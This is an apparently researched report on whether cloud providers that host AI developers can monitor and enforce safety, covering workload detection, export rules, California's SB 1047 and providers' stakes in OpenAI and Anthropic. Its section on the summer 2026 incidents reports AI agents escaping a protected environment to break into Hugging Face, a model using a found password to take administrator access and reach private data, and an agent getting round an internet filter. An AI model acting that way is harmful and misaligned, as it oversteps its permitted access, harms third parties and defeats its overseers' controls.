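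The total does not show whether the chips trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered questions from the public. But large-scale training has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular ways and exchange little data with the internet. Commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

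It is less certain how reliably software can recognise the pattern. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs that used ten different model designs. Researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of equipment, so recognising jobs in a commercial data centre would probably be harder. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. If a provider handled 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of them frontier training runs, and its software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would find nine or ten of the frontier runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. A provider that feared a fine might report all 60 or so to the government.

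A customer can also disguise a training run by changing how the chips work together, though this would probably slow the training. Training methods also change over time, so a provider would have to keep updating its software.

### Why a safety test is invisible to the host

A developer often tests a model for dangerous abilities by giving it questions and tasks and examining the results. The cloud provider can see that its chips are processing requests, but without access to the customer's code and data, it can't easily distinguish questions about making a biological weapon from questions about cooking. It therefore can't confirm that a safety test took place.

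Heim and colleagues suggest that providers use confidential computing rather than read their customers' code and data. Some modern chips have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. A developer could run an agreed evaluation there, and the chip would produce a signed statement of which test ran and its result. The provider or a regulator could check the signature without seeing the model. In 2024 these methods still needed work before companies could rely on them for such checks.

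Confidential computing could make it harder for a developer to lie about having run a test. Someone would still have to choose a test that detects the important dangers and decide which results are acceptable.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A host can learn little about a customer's conduct from its own records, as Microsoft found when journalists investigated one of its customers. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May the company had said that a review found no evidence of the Israeli defence ministry breaking those terms.

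Microsoft ordered a new review. Its investigators read the company's own financial records, emails and other documents, but did not open the customer's files. They found that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and this finding supported parts of the reporting. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for the unit. He acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its promises to protect customers' privacy.

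Microsoft could see how much storage its customer used and where, but it could not tell from this whether the customer was storing phone calls or weather data. Once it had a reason to suspect a breach, it could cut off the services within weeks. By then the unit had reportedly moved the data out of the Netherlands.

Microsoft's customer was a military unit accused of surveillance, and judging the safety of a new AI model would have been harder. Microsoft also acted under pressure from the press and its own staff, without a court order or a fine, much as OctoML had dropped Civitai after a leak.

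### The US rules on foreign customers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This requirement was meant to protect national security. For both safety and security, the order also required developers to report their own large training runs and safety test results to the government. Heim and colleagues noted that the order did not assign anyone to check those reports, and suggested that cloud providers could help. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

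In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who rented a single ordinary server, and to report large training runs. Critics, including a government advisory committee, objected that the rules would do little against hackers, invade customers' privacy and put US providers at a disadvantage. The proposal was mainly a security measure, and the department does not appear to have adopted it.

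The Trump administration turned to export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology to other countries. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, issued guidance about companies that rent out AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that supplying advanced chips to such a company became a "red flag" if the company would use them to train models for businesses based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter must look into a red flag before going ahead. BIS was worried about military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, and the guidance did not address whether a model was safe for the public.

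Chip rental remained a large gap. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) stated in July that US law did not generally stop a data centre in Southeast Asia from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not legally import them.

### The export rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to businesses headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another embargoed country. The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it later uses chips it already has for that purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers on this scale have 90 days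 to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

The threshold is low, at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate of use in the earlier example, 750 such chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore affects many customers who are nowhere near training a frontier model.

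BIS expects foreign data centres to check who owns their customers, and exporters to keep records of those checks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) more mildly calls this a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping, but under either reading exporters can't protect themselves by not asking for the information.

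This rule largely removes the incentive to stay ignorant that ordinary knowledge rules create. In the earlier example, the cloud provider that preferred not to look would have audited once its chance of liability without an audit passed 52%. One way to raise the chance above that level is to presume that the provider knew when a customer refuses to answer.

A data centre may have to ask its customers about their own customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. Some operators will probably find it easier to turn away anyone whose ownership or business is hard to trace, as banks did.

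A written duty is supposed to tell companies in advance what they must do, but BIS weakened that advantage by reinterpreting an older rule. From October 2023, the rule barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies thought it did not cover rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS now considers some of those rentals to have been illegal when they were made. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

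The rule's purpose is national security. BIS (2026) describes it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. A French developer that has never tested its model for dangerous abilities would therefore pass the ownership check, even though a careful Chinese developer would fail it. The rule also applies only to chip exports, so it does not cover an American developer training in an American data centre.

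### Whether BIS had the power to make the rule

BIS had told companies that renting out computing was not an export. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers to regulate such rentals. WilmerHale therefore finds it unclear whether BIS had authority to impose everything in the November rule, and a data centre operator that loses customers may well ask a court to decide.

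The bill would settle much of that doubt. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let BIS control "remote access" to restricted technology on national security grounds, but would leave the details to later regulations. Freshfields describes the definition as covering negligence as well as actual knowledge that someone was using the technology remotely. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises for defining cloud services too narrowly. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

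Another route opened in early December, when congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed that bill every year for decades. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. It too is a security measure, and Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

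### California's vetoed duty for cluster operators

California came closer to giving cloud providers a duty meant mainly to improve safety. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Most of the bill dealt with developers, but one section covered companies that operate large computing clusters. That section applied whenever a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

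The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, source of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer came back for that much computing, and keep its records for seven years. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was training or running on its machines. Unlike the federal proposals, these requirements would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

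SB 1047 would have required the operator to know who was using its machines and to be able to stop them, which a cloud provider could do without reading anyone's code. The operator would not have had to check whether the developer had tested its model. The developer would have needed a safety plan and, from 2026, an outside auditor.

The penalties for operators were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations. They might have been enough for a duty that was mainly record-keeping. But in the earlier example, where a regulator inspected a quarter of providers each year, the fine had to exceed $16 million to make the safety work worthwhile.

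Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers.

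A legislator who wanted to go further than SB 1047 could copy the presumption in the export rule. If a developer refused to show its cloud provider the results of its safety tests, the law would treat the provider as knowing that no results existed. Providers would then have a strong reason to ask for the results. But judging whether a test report is any good is harder than looking up where a company has its headquarters, because it takes someone who understands the model.

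## Cloud providers that own shares in the developers they host

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build AI models themselves, so they employ people who could judge whether a developer's safety tests were any good. Each also owns a large stake in a frontier developer it hosts. A disaster caused by that developer would cost them money even if no court held them liable, which gives them a reason to care about safety that a cloud provider without a stake lacks. But they would also lose money by cutting the developer off.

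### What the three companies own and earn

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Azure became the only cloud OpenAI could use. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that relations became strained as OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up control of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's stake was about 27% after that deal but had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Under an April 2026 agreement, OpenAI can work with other cloud providers but must keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap.

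Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, took the size of their stakes from Anthropic's final prospectus. At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. (Amazon also holds notes that can turn into shares under certain conditions. If it converted them all, it would own 23.6%.)

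| Cloud provider | Developer | Stake | What the developer has agreed to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% (September 2026) | An additional $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% (November 2026) | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | At least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 |

Microsoft has ties to Anthropic too. It bought shares alongside the listing, and Anthropic has committed to spend $44.9 billion with it.

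OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to the end of September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of the $625 billion in signed contracts that Microsoft had yet to fulfil, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*.

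Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's Claude models to businesses through their cloud accounts. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud company bills the customer and keeps a fee. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the fee averaged about 16 cents per dollar in 2025.

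### What a suspension would cost the owner

At the September rate, OpenAI is worth about $760 million a week to Microsoft. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI for a week over a safety problem, it would probably lose less than that, because part of the money is a share of OpenAI's sales and OpenAI might make up the missed computing later.

For Amazon, the shares matter more than the rent. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, or about $210 million a week. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon $1.6 billion on paper, which is more than seven weeks of that spending. If news of a suspension knocked 10% off the price, Amazon would lose $16 billion. (The percentages are invented.)

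Only an enormous liability would justify such a loss. If suspending Anthropic removed a 10% chance that Amazon would have to pay for a disaster, Amazon would gain from the suspension only if the potential payment exceeded $160 billion. Anthropic would lose far more than Amazon from a suspension, so even a small chance of one might worry it. But Anthropic can also work out what a suspension would cost Amazon, so it may not believe the threat.

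The contract also makes it risky for Amazon to suspend Anthropic's service. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's $110 billion agreement is non-cancellable unless Amazon commits a material breach. If Amazon stopped the service and a court later ruled that it had no right to, Anthropic might be free to spend the rest of the money elsewhere. A law that required the suspension would largely remove this risk, since Anthropic would struggle to argue that Amazon breached the contract by obeying the law.

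As a milder step, Amazon or Google could keep a new model out of its catalogue until the developer produced satisfactory test results, while leaving the developer's chips running. The cloud company would lose only its fees on that model, so the developer has more reason to take the threat seriously. But the step would achieve less, because customers could still buy the model directly from Anthropic or through another cloud.

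### Where a developer could go instead

OpenAI already has alternatives to Azure, including Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Anthropic has spread its work even more widely. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that, besides its deals with the three big cloud companies, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for all of Anthropic's agreements for computing, chips and data centres, some of which are conditional.

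Moving between suppliers is still difficult. Anthropic told investors that shifting its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Software must be written or adjusted for each of Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. Anthropic uses all three, so it has already done much of this work, but it would also need to find a rival cloud with enough spare chips. Anthropic said that TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, had at times been unable to meet demand.

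A sudden cut-off could hurt a developer for months, because no other supplier would have tens of thousands of idle chips ready. But a safety requirement that took effect in two years would give the developer time to sign with a less demanding supplier. Some suppliers can also leave their contracts more easily than others. Under the terms that Inter Capital described before the listing, either side could end the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, though the deal has since grown and the larger version may have different terms. SpaceXAI builds a competing model, so it might welcome a reason to use such a clause.

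A cloud provider's threat to cut off a developer would weaken further if the developer had its own data centres, because no provider can switch off machines that the developer owns or leases and runs itself. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is close to doing without rented computing, but a law that relied on cloud providers to enforce safety would give both another reason to build their own data centres.

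### Whether owning shares makes a provider more careful

The strongest reason to expect more enforcement from a provider that owns shares in a developer is the amount it could lose. If a disaster halved Anthropic's share price, Amazon would lose about $80 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a loss from 2% to 1% would be worth $800 million a year to Amazon, 200 times the cost of enforcement in the earlier example. Amazon would also bear part of any damages Anthropic had to pay, even if no one sued Amazon. A $10 billion judgment against Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by roughly $1.5 billion.

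Losses on this scale would hurt Amazon but would not threaten its survival. Just before the listing, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about 5% of Amazon's market value, and Google's was worth about 4% of its parent Alphabet's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Microsoft depends on OpenAI more for revenue. Corden (2026), in *Around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis that traced most of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. On 4 December 2026, Microsoft's shares fell by about 3% after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets (International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%*). But the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by about 2% the same day, so OpenAI may explain only a small part of the drop.

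That fall followed disappointing sales, and an owner has as much reason to fear slow growth as to fear an accident. Suppose a safety pause would cost 1% of Anthropic's value and a disaster would cost half of it. The pause is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of a disaster by at least two percentage points. That threshold is the same for Amazon, with its $161 billion stake, as for someone with ten shares, because a bigger stake raises the pause's cost and benefit in equal proportion. Anthropic also pays Amazon for hosting, and pays more as it trains and sells more.

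Ownership therefore gives a cloud provider roughly the same incentive to care about safety as the developer's other shareholders have. Shareholders care about what a disaster would do to the company, including any damages it could pay, but other people bear the harm beyond that. For a developer as rich as Anthropic, this excess harm matters only in a very large disaster. Liability could make the provider take that harm into account too, up to what the provider itself could pay.

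An owner also needs a way to influence the developer. Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer at Anthropic, and Google's shares carry no votes either. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Amazon would therefore have to negotiate with Anthropic, unlike the parent companies that Akey and Appel studied.

A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer could use its future investments to enforce safety standards. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, in instalments of $5 billion that each depend on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Google has committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets. An investor could similarly attach a safety condition to an instalment, such as requiring an outside evaluator to test the latest model first. Anthropic would have less reason to accept such a condition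 now that it can raise money on the stock market.

Access to information is a harder problem because the owners are also competitors. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might use what they learn about its operations to improve their own products, or give scarce computing power to rivals they have invested in. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. If Google asked to examine an unreleased Claude model for safety reasons, Anthropic could reasonably suspect a competitive motive. An independent auditor could examine the model and give Google only the conclusions.

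### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board is the clearest example of a cloud company reviewing a developer's models for safety. Microsoft (2023) described the board, whose procedures date from 2021, in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. If a model reached a capability level the two companies had agreed on, the board had to review it before its first release or its use in a further product. The review included assessing what the model could do. By then, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

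Microsoft emphasised that it had set up this process "well ahead of regulation or external commitments". Fear of liability may have been part of the reason, but Microsoft was also putting OpenAI's models into its own products, where a dangerous or embarrassing failure would have hurt Microsoft too.

Microsoft reportedly caused the board's best-known failure. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation's account of a 2022 test, in which Microsoft quietly tried GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Windows Central covered an earlier report of the test and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed that report's allegations.

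If the *New Yorker* is right, Microsoft was supposed to act as a check on the developer but was in more of a hurry than the developer was. Its search engine was far behind Google's, and the new model might help it catch up. A cloud provider that only rented out machines would have had no such product to promote. The board also seems to have had no way to stop one of the two companies that ran it.

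It is unclear whether the board still exists. The estate suing Microsoft over the killing in Connecticut alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o in 2024, so some kind of joint review may still have existed then. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been able to work with other cloud providers, which presumably makes it harder for Microsoft to delay a release.

The estate's lawsuit also shows how liability could discourage reviews like these. If the alleged approval counts against Microsoft, other cloud providers could avoid the same accusation by refusing to sit on a safety board. A rule that held a provider liable for failing to review its largest customers' models would remove the advantage of refusing.

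### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In November Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued several developers. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* says that OpenAI did not discover what had happened until days later.

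NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes Anthropic's own incidents, which the company disclosed in its October filing. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, someone mistakenly left the testing environment connected to the internet. Four models got into real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One of them was working on a task it could not complete. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed some settings and reached a person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to avoid human oversight.

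It isn't publicly clear who owned the machines in each of these cases. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment described in the complaint as "within OpenAI", but a developer can build such an environment on rented chips. Anthropic's tests also involved a partner, whose equipment may have been elsewhere.

A cloud provider's options depended on whose machines the agents ran on. If they ran on the developer's own machines, a cloud provider could not have shut them down. If they ran on rented machines, the provider could have cut their connection and might have noticed unusual traffic to outside systems. But it would still have had to distinguish a real attack from a cybersecurity test, which is designed to look like one.

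The developers ordered the pauses that followed. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training for two weeks, and in September it paused more work on its most capable models after another agent got round an internet filter. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and riskier forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also delayed training a new flagship model by more than a month, but that was to protect the model from theft. Anthropic warned investors that pauses like these could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

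No cloud provider is publicly known to have demanded, audited or suspended anything in response to the incidents.

The lawsuits that followed were against developers. A nonprofit sued OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The November complaint names Google as a developer, along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It does not name Amazon or Microsoft. These lawsuits therefore give Amazon and Microsoft little direct reason to look more closely at the developers they host.

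### When the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the US government tried to make Anthropic's business partners stop dealing with it, for reasons unrelated to making its models safer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no business that worked with the military could have any commercial dealings with the company.

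Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced them to choose between those contracts and renting chips to Anthropic, which could hardly have trained or run its models without their chips. In March all three said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside the Pentagon. Late that month a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the court decides the whole case.

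The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits it had placed on its own models. A cloud provider's power to cut off a developer would have helped the Pentagon do this as much as it would help a safety regulator enforce standards, so a law that strengthened that power would need to say who may order its use and let the developer appeal. Amazon and Google's investments may have helped protect Anthropic, since both companies stood to lose billions if it collapsed. They would have the same reason to resist an order to suspend Anthropic over a dangerous model.
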